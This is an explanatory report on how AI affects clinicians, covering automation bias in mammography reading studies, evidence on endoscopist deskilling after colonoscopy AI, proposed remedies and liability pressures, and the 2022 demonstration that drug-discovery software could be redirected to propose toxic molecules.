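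The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading. If the inexperienced group would have scored 65% unaided, for instance, right suggestions raised their score by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 45. A wrong category is also less serious than a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories sometimes lead to the same care.

Experience seems to protect readers best when the AI raises a false alarm. Inexperienced readers in the experiment were significantly more likely than the others to accept a category that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans. When an AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did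 so in 63% of readings with or without AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents made the right decision about a patient's care 84.0% of the time when the AI's risk estimate was correct and 67.3% of the time when it was wrong. Advanced residents did about as well either way, while those early in their training did much worse when the estimate was wrong.

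People also defer to bad advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally under both labels. A fair test of an AI adviser therefore has to compare it with a human colleague who is also sometimes wrong.

### Missing what the AI did not flag

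When an AI misses a tumour, it gives the radiologist no finding to question. Older mammography software already had this problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which the software's incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers that they had read correctly without it.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied this problem by tracking readers' eyes as they used a current commercial product. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with software from Lunit, which marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The Nottingham researchers chose the cases so that the software was wrong on nearly half of them. The software missed 14 cancers and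 raised 14 false alarms, but found 26 cancers and cleared six healthy women.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to five or six.

When the AI wrongly marked something on a healthy woman's mammogram, the readers were more likely to clear her if they saw the marks than if they didn't. Their median specificity on these mammograms rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Low scores beside the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

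The eye-tracking data only partly explain the missed cancers. Readers' eyes paused 0.44 times a second on these cases with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), Taib attributes the missed tumours to reduced search effort. But the rate of pauses fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by nearly half. Some readers may have looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless when the AI didn't flag it.

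Part of the result may instead be due to readers becoming more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. All ten did the unaided round first, and the changes in both missed cancers and false alarms amount to recalling fewer women. A comparison group reading twice without AI could have ruled this out.

### From the test room to the clinic

Like most reader studies, both mammography experiments used enriched test sets, with far more cancers or AI errors than a clinic would see. This was hard to avoid because missed cancers are rare. If six in every 1,000 women have cancer and the AI misses one cancer in seven, a team would need about 16,000 ordinary mammograms to collect 14 missed cancers.

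Enrichment can change how people read, and it could make the harm look larger or smaller than it is. The AI cleared 20 of the Nottingham cases, and 14 of those women had cancer. In ordinary screening, an AI's all-clear is almost always right, so a radiologist who has seen thousands of correct ones has less reason to keep searching than the readers in the experiment did. But those readers might have tried harder in a clinic, with real patients at stake.

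In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, participants relied more on AI under time pressure. Hospitals often buy AI because they are short of time, so their staff may be checking its output under similar pressure.

The samples were also small. The 32-percentage-point drop in Nottingham represents four or five cancers for a typical reader, all missed by one vendor's software. Hall notes that the readers had little experience working with AI, although they had plenty with mammograms. With practice, they might learn which cancers the software tends to miss, or come to trust it more.

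The German screening study provides a rough check in working clinics. Software analysed every mammogram and classed more than half as normal, but only radiologists who chose a particular viewer saw this label. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports how many cancers screening found in mammograms the software had classed as normal.

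| Mammograms the AI classed as normal | Number | Cancers found | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | 154,891 | 20 | 13 |
| Neither radiologist used it | 107,164 | 25 | 23 |

At the rate in the second row, screening would have found about 36 cancers in the first group, so the label may have led radiologists to overlook about 16. The evidence for this is weak, because radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time.

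The same software also had a safety net. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other reader would have caught some of these cancers anyway, but 204 is still far more than 16.

### When radiologists overrule the AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists were more critical of AI than of each other. Either a commercial AI or one of five radiologists first marked anything suspicious on mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then saw the marks and made the final decision. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of them correcting it were about twice as high if it came from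 the AI. They also made corrections more often when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI (19.1% of cases, compared with 13.6% when they did not know).

Most of this advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms. Across both AI and human first readers, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms but only 20 of 52 missed cancers. This agrees with the Nottingham finding that radiologists handle false alarms better than omissions.

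The extra scrutiny did not make the AI a good substitute for the first radiologist. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, and none that a colleague had marked.

Radiologists may also have been too sceptical of the AI in ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial that used it as a third reader. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus meetings recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by only one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% in the AI's group had cancer, against 3.4% in the radiologist's group. That is about 10 cancers per 1,000 women flagged by the AI alone and 5 per 1,000 flagged by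 one radiologist alone. The researchers caution that the AI may have flagged signs that are harder for people to see. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, should show whether the meetings dismissed real tumours.

These findings are compatible with MASAI's good results. The Nottingham figure of 39% applies only to cancers that the AI missed, whereas MASAI counted all cancers, including the larger number that an accurate AI flags. An eye-tracking study in the Netherlands, described in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), also measured accuracy across all cases. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and were more accurate overall with AI, although the study found no clear change in sensitivity or specificity alone. With AI, they also spent longer looking at the areas that contained tumours. Jessie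 Gommers, a lead researcher on the study, said that low AI scores probably reassured readers and helped them move faster through normal cases. That reassurance could do harm when the AI has missed a cancer.

### A break-even sum

Whether AI helps a reader overall depends on how many cancers it misses. Suppose it raises the reader's sensitivity by g percentage points on cancers that it finds, and lowers it by 32 points, the Nottingham figure, on cancers that it misses. If it misses a share m of all cancers, the overall change in the reader's sensitivity is:

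(1 − m) × g − m × 32

This is positive only if m is less than g/(g + 32). If the gain were 8 points, a value chosen for illustration rather than measured, the break-even share would be 8/40, or 20%. The table also shows the result if the loss in real clinics were 10 points instead of 32.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Overall change with a 32-point loss | Overall change with a 10-point loss |
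|---|---|---|
| 5% | +6.0 points | +7.1 points |
| 14% | +2.4 points | +5.5 points |
| 20% | 0 | +4.4 points |
| 35% | −6.0 points | +1.7 points |

Sossavi and colleagues cite a study in which an AI missed 14% of cancers, less than the break-even share. The AI tested in Nottingham missed 35% of the cancers in the test set, but only because the researchers had selected the cases that way, so their result can't show whether the product does more harm than good in a clinic.

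The share of cancers the AI misses also depends on the scanner. The AI tested in Switzerland missed about a third of the cancers on Philips scans before anyone adjusted its threshold. At that rate, and with a 32-point loss, a radiologist would do better without it, even if the same software helped on Siemens scans in the same hospital. A hospital therefore can't assume that a radiologist will make up for distribution shift, because the radiologist's performance may fall along with the AI's.

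This sum covers only sensitivity. A hospital would also have to count false alarms, overdiagnosis and any time saved.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The simplest remedy is a warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people sorted tissue samples for an invented disease with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In the first, with 175 university students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its errors less often than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third experiment, people with AI still made more errors than people working alone, although the warning gave some protection. The task was easy to do well unaided, so the AI could add little benefit to offset its errors. For that reason, although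 the experiments are a good test of whether warnings remove the bias, they are a poor guide to whether doctors are better off with AI.

Results with clinicians are less encouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after learning that the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Deliberate errors in a language model's output still misled them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm.

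Another approach is to show the person checking the AI how uncertain its results are. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system that sorts its results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and uncertain results, for which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Its developers reported a sensitivity of 93% or 95% (the article gives both figures), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unaided reading, with no significant difference in specificity. They presented these results at a conference in late 2026 and say that larger reader studies are still needed. Hiding the uncertain results may be riskier. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that hiding them reduced the total harm from automation bias but increased false negatives, which are usually the more serious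 error in cancer screening.

Displaying uncertainty also can't help when the AI is confident and wrong. Explanations don't reliably fix this either. A common form of explanation is a coloured map of the areas of an image that influenced the AI's score, but Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that these maps can make an incorrect assessment more convincing.

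Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends that radiologists form their own opinion before opening the AI's output. This addresses missed cancers, because an AI that flags nothing can't narrow a search the radiologist has already finished. The German safety net worked this way, but the "normal" label appeared in the worklist before anyone had read the scan. If the label did cause radiologists to overlook cancers, showing it later would be an obvious change to test.

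In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents assessed 112 examinations alone, then reconsidered them four weeks later with AI. The residents could see their original answers and changed only 9.7% of them. Their sensitivity, judged against two experts' joint opinion, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. The residents also moved 91 readings to a less suspicious category, so someone who reads an examination before seeing the AI's answer can still drop a correct suspicion because of it.

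Reading the images before seeing the AI output takes more time, and a radiologist who expects an alert might search less carefully the first time. None of these studies randomly assigned radiologists to see the same AI output before or after their own reading, which would be the best test of this remedy. Gommers's group is investigating whether AI results should appear immediately or only on request.

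A hospital can also change the AI's operating threshold. The Nottingham team recommends that vendors prioritize reducing missed cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. But more marks take longer to check. Median reading time in the team's experiment was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### Legal pressure to agree with the AI

Every remedy that encourages independent judgement depends on doctors being willing to overrule the AI, but doing so may increase their legal risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on a study in *NEJM AI*, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in simulated malpractice cases. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed and another had missed a lung cancer. When the AI had found the problem, 72.9% of jurors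 sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% did so in the cancer case.

In the brain bleed case, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that about 56% of jurors sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, and half did when the AI had also missed the bleed. That share fell to a third when jurors were told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong.

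A radiologist who dismisses an AI's alarm can end up in court over it only if the alarm was true, and a jury may then hold the disagreement with the AI against them. Ordering another scan is therefore safer for the doctor, even when it is unlikely to help the patient. If radiologists respond by ordering more scans, they will lose some of the scepticism that made false alarms fairly harmless in the experiments. This is still a prediction, because the mock trials measured jurors' opinions rather than radiologists' behaviour, and *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the idea that AI increases defensive testing as an untested hypothesis.

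Reading a scan before seeing the AI's output may also reduce the legal risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which the same research group gave 282 people another version of the brain bleed case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's warning already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the warning. The patient suffered the same injury either way.

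Real cases are only beginning to appear. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A broad shield would make it safer for clinicians to overrule an AI, but could also make it safer to accept its answer without checking. Dratsch and Gommers both argue that radiologists need to feel accountable for their own decisions in order to resist automation bias.

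The association also wants vendors to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure has a clearer benefit, because jurors were more lenient once they knew the AI's error rate, and the students who read about errors were less likely to follow them.

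## Do people lose the skill the AI replaces?

Automation bias affects doctors while the AI is running. Using AI could also make them worse at working without it, which would matter in an outage and whenever they have to notice that the AI is wrong.

A doctor who does badly with the AI off may have lost a skill, may never have acquired it, or may just be trying less hard. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, renewed practice should in principle reverse deskilling, the loss of a skill. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, uses the term "never-skilling" for trainees who rely on AI so early that the skill never develops. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's prompts may still have the skill but search less carefully, and a reminder might be enough to fix that.

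*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring deskilling by comparing people's unaided decisions after a period of using AI with the decisions they would have made if they had never used it. Researchers can't observe the second set of decisions directly, so they need a comparison group that never had the AI. The best-known study of deskilling in medicine had no such group.

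### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems for colonoscopy analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

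*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before installation with AI-off examinations from the three months after it, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

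Before the doctors started using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, with the AI off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The rate fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

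| Centre | Before AI | After installation, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Much of the drop came from the five female endoscopists, whose adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If everyone had kept to their earlier rates, the group would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, including about 26 patients of the five women.

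Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, concluded that the best performers declined the most. This may be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. A centre that happens to have an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, with or without AI. But regression to the mean would explain the differences between centres better than it would explain a fall in the overall rate.

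The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same after the AI arrived, so the endoscopists seem to have missed mainly smaller or less dangerous growths. Siddique was reassured that they also found no fewer cancers (eight, compared with six before). This is weaker evidence, because fourteen cancers are too few to show much and the main reason to remove adenomas is to prevent cancers that would appear years later.

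### Other explanations for the fall

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried endoscopists might have found fewer adenomas even without losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of colonoscopies in the study.

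The suspension may still have changed which patients the endoscopists saw. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, but they did not know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks some differences between the two groups of patients probably remained. Zhou also notes that the study had no data on how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. If they had started to withdraw it faster, that would point to haste or reduced effort rather than lost skill.

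Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues defend their result by arguing that the skills of such experienced doctors would not have drifted by themselves in so short a time. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that skills change over time anyway, but the doctors' experience also makes a true loss of skill less likely. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest something closer to reduced effort, that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it.

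The AI-on days make the study harder to interpret. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, which is also below the 28.4% from before the centres introduced AI. Perhaps relying on the AI had made endoscopists search less carefully even when it was on, and its prompts only partly made up for this. Or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, which lowered the rate on all days, while the AI helped a little. Data from similar centres without AI over the same winter would have helped distinguish these explanations.

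Budzyń and colleagues accept most of these limitations. Critics wrote several letters to the journal, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) under the study's own title. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Benefits while the AI is on

Randomised trials have generally found that AI helps endoscopists detect more growths while it is on. *Polyp detection with colonoscopy assisted by the GI Genius*, by Seager, Sharp and colleagues, reports on COLO-DETECT, a trial of 2,032 patients in 12 English hospitals. Endoscopists found an average of 1.56 adenomas per examination with AI and 1.21 without it, an adjusted difference of 0.36 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57). Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7%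 without.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that deskilling could have inflated these gains. COLO-DETECT randomised patients just before their examinations, so it compared AI with no AI in hospitals already using the system. If using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, the comparison group in such a trial does worse than it would have before AI, which makes the AI look better than it is. In the Polish centres, the AI seemed to add about three points compared with days without it, but detection with AI was three points lower than before the centres installed it.

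This is only a possibility. Zhou notes that testing it would require checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, mentions a large trial that randomised clusters instead of individual patients and still found a benefit. That result would be evidence against the theory if the comparison clusters had never used the AI.

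It is also unclear how much the additional adenomas matter. Many are tiny, and according to the same review, no randomised trial has shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. The American Gastroenterological Association's guideline makes no recommendation for or against the technology. The gain in detection sometimes disappears in everyday use. At Zhou's unit at Stanford, the detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the system.

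### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

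| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The interval rules out a fall as large as the adjusted Polish estimate (an odds ratio of 0.69), but not a fall from 28% to about 23%.

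Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the harm may fade once endoscopists stop using AI. That would suggest their habits had changed more than that they had lost skill, although working unaided again could also have restored a lost skill.

There are other possible reasons for the difference. The experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out growths under 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed. For the inexperienced doctors, the average examination in the last phase came almost a year and a half after the average one in the first, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

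The Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its endoscopists kept switching between working with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed the 4,712 colonoscopies in the analysis. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and it improved among those whose initial rate was at least 25%. Continued exposure to AI therefore can't fully explain the Polish result.

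This study has weaknesses too. Three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, notes that the team included developers of the AI and that the study included no beginners. The researchers matched the patients examined with and without AI to make the two groups similar, but 1.8% of those examined without AI had invasive cancer, compared with 0.7% of those examined with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers attribute this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients. If so, the two groups may also have differed in how many adenomas they had.

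Together, these studies make it unlikely that AI always causes a large, lasting loss of skill in experienced endoscopists. A smaller loss is still possible, and so is a temporary drop in effort on days when they work without AI.

### Learning with AI from the start

Beginners have less skill to lose, but they may miss the practice they need to acquire it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the first 1,000 examinations that each of six endoscopists performed without AI after training. The three who had trained with AI did better, finding adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. They also seemed to search for about a minute longer, perhaps because they had learned from frequent prompts to look closely, although the times were missing for 38% of examinations.

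This comparison covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, so it is less precise than it looks. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to a training method. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With that much variation, two groups of three doctors could easily differ by five percentage points whatever their training.

Short radiology courses that use AI have had encouraging results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer assistance scored an average of 52 afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two studies of medical students. Training with AI helped students recognise hip fractures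 but made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays. The hip fracture students practised on 100 cases, and the chest X-ray students on only 15. AI can evidently teach well, but these courses were designed for teaching, unlike years of routine work in which the AI marks every image first.

Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, tested eight radiology residents on 150 chest X-rays. When AI was optional, the residents asked for it in 70% of cases, and they made smaller errors with it than without it. The researchers use the term resilience to deskilling for the residents' ability to resist the AI's mistakes during the test, but that is closer to resisting automation bias. They did not test whether the residents' unaided reading had changed after months of using AI.

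Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the Polish study for practising radiologists. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The concern in radiology therefore rests on evidence from colonoscopy, experiments with wrong advice, and other kinds of work.

Some of the clearest evidence of failure to learn comes from programming. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly at diagnosing errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work.

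*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it. They had chosen to ask, so some of them may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

### When losing the skill does no harm

Not every lost skill is worth preserving. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen and fix a problem if something went wrong (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Better tools had made much of the old skill unnecessary, and hospitals that rejected them to preserve it would have put patients through larger operations for little reason.

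Van de Sande and colleagues argue that an endoscopist who can rely on AI to spot growths might pay more attention to getting every part of the bowel on camera, or to deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong.

Chehade's comparison works best where the machine is reliable and has a backup, such as a second system that runs when the first one fails. It leaves out patients who had complications before the tools improved. A surgeon also usually finds out during the operation that something has gone wrong and can call for help, whereas an endoscopist who misses an adenoma has no reason to call for help.

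Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that a cyber-attack or a computer failure could suddenly leave doctors without AI. The cost depends partly on how often this happens. Suppose the AI is off for a share s of examinations. Let g be the change in the detection rate when the AI is on and d the loss when it is off, both compared with the rate before anyone had AI. The overall change is:

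(1 − s) × g − s × d

The table sets d at 6 points, the Polish estimate, and uses three values of g. The first is the average gain in the 44 trials. The second is based on the assumption that deskilling had lowered detection in those trials' comparison groups by 6 points. The third is the Polish result for AI-on days.

| Detection with AI on, compared with before AI | Overall change if AI is off for 1% of examinations | Overall change if AI is off for half |
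|---|---|---|
| +8 points | +7.9 | +1.0 |
| +2 points | +1.9 | −2.0 |
| −3.1 points | −3.1 | −4.6 |

Rare outages make little difference to the average in any row, though they could be serious for the patients affected. It matters much more whether doctors with AI do better than they did before they had it, and COLO-DETECT could not measure this.

The case for letting people lose a skill is weakest where their job is to check the machine. Wu argues that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to recognise the machine's mistakes. Radiologists who read every scan, as in the MASAI and EDITH trials, need their unaided skill every day because the AI can't help them find the cancers it misses. Endoscopists need theirs too, because AI can't mark a growth that the camera never shows. In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point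 out that current systems don't warn endoscopists when they have left part of the bowel unseen or withdrawn the camera too quickly.

Research on pilots suggests that the ability to check a machine may be among the first skills people lose. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. But Budzyń and colleagues cite other research in which heavy use of automation also weakened manual flying skills.

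### Ways to protect unaided skill

The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors in general, Levartovsky and Kopylov for trainees, and Siddique for the best performers. None of them cites a trial showing that it works.

The Polish endoscopists already had a lot of such practice. After the AI arrived, they did 648 of 1,382 examinations without it, and detection fell in those 648. If the AI caused the fall, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also did about half of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate did not fall. Neither study compared different amounts of unaided work, so nobody knows how much is enough, or whether unaided work helps without feedback on what the doctor missed.

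Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a centre would need about 800 unaided examinations before the AI arrived and 800 afterwards, which would take an individual endoscopist years. Cancer is much rarer in breast screening, so a service would do better to test its radiologists regularly, without AI, on old mammograms with known outcomes.

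Wu suggests that trainees interpret each image before seeing the AI's assessment. The previous section discussed this as a remedy for automation bias, but it would also let trainees practice unaided on every case and then learn from an immediate second opinion. Cîrlig and colleagues, who tested a similar sequence with residents, say that only longer studies can show whether repeated training with AI builds independent skill or dependence.

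Researchers have tested some protective designs outside medicine. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which feedback encouraged people to think about how they were using a language-model assistant. They gave it less of the work, which may help them keep learning, but they did no better afterwards than people who had worked without AI. Earlier experiments with assistants that withhold direct answers had a similar result.

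Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." The leading proposal is for endoscopists to practice without AI. Hospitals could test it by randomly assigning endoscopists to different amounts of this practice, including one group that never uses AI, and then comparing how many adenomas each group finds without AI.

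## Can the same tool be used to cause harm?

Automation bias and deskilling can hurt patients even when everyone means well. Misuse requires a person who wants to do harm and a tool that would help them do it, so it is a much bigger concern for drug design than for radiology.

### The 2022 demonstration

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses AI to look for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on how new science might affect chemical and biological weapons, invited the company to give a talk on how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never thought about such misuse.

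While preparing the talk, they found that their software could propose about 40,000 molecules within hours that it predicted to be highly toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the resemblance to their routine work startled them. Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist at the company, said that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

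Urbina and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. They decided not to narrow the list or test any of the molecules. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that this decision was "exactly right". They presented the result at the conference and published it in 2022 in a commentary with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute. They also briefed the White House's science office.

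The demonstration showed that a good purpose does not make a tool harmless. The company had built its software to find medicines, but the software could also propose poisons.

The demonstration did not show that any of the molecules would work as predicted, because nobody made them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, likewise says that the researchers showed how easily someone could redirect a system built for therapy, but not that the molecules it proposed were toxic. A prediction of toxicity is only a score, and many drug candidates with promising scores later fail. The scores may also be least reliable for the most novel molecules, because these differ most from the model's training data.

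Turning a list of molecules into a chemical weapon and using it also takes skills and materials that design software does not supply. Nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons.

### How much risk did the software add?

Critics accepted the result but thought the marginal risk was small. A few weeks after the commentary appeared, von Csefalvay (2022) argued in *A different shade of grey* that specialists had long known that people could misuse these methods, that the software could not reliably judge whether anyone could make a molecule at a reasonable cost, and that a weapon has to meet many requirements besides toxicity. On this view, a list of new candidates would not bring an attack closer, because anyone willing to use chemical weapons could choose from existing ones.

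Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly shown that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice". She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology made weapons easier to develop.

The critics' case depends on what share of the people who set out to make such a weapon already have a workable design. If that share is d, and a share m of those people get through all the later steps, then the share who succeed is d × m. If AI gave everyone who set out to make the weapon a workable design, the share who succeed would rise to m, an increase by a factor of 1/d. That would be a rise of only a ninth if d is 90%, but a tenfold rise if d is 10%.

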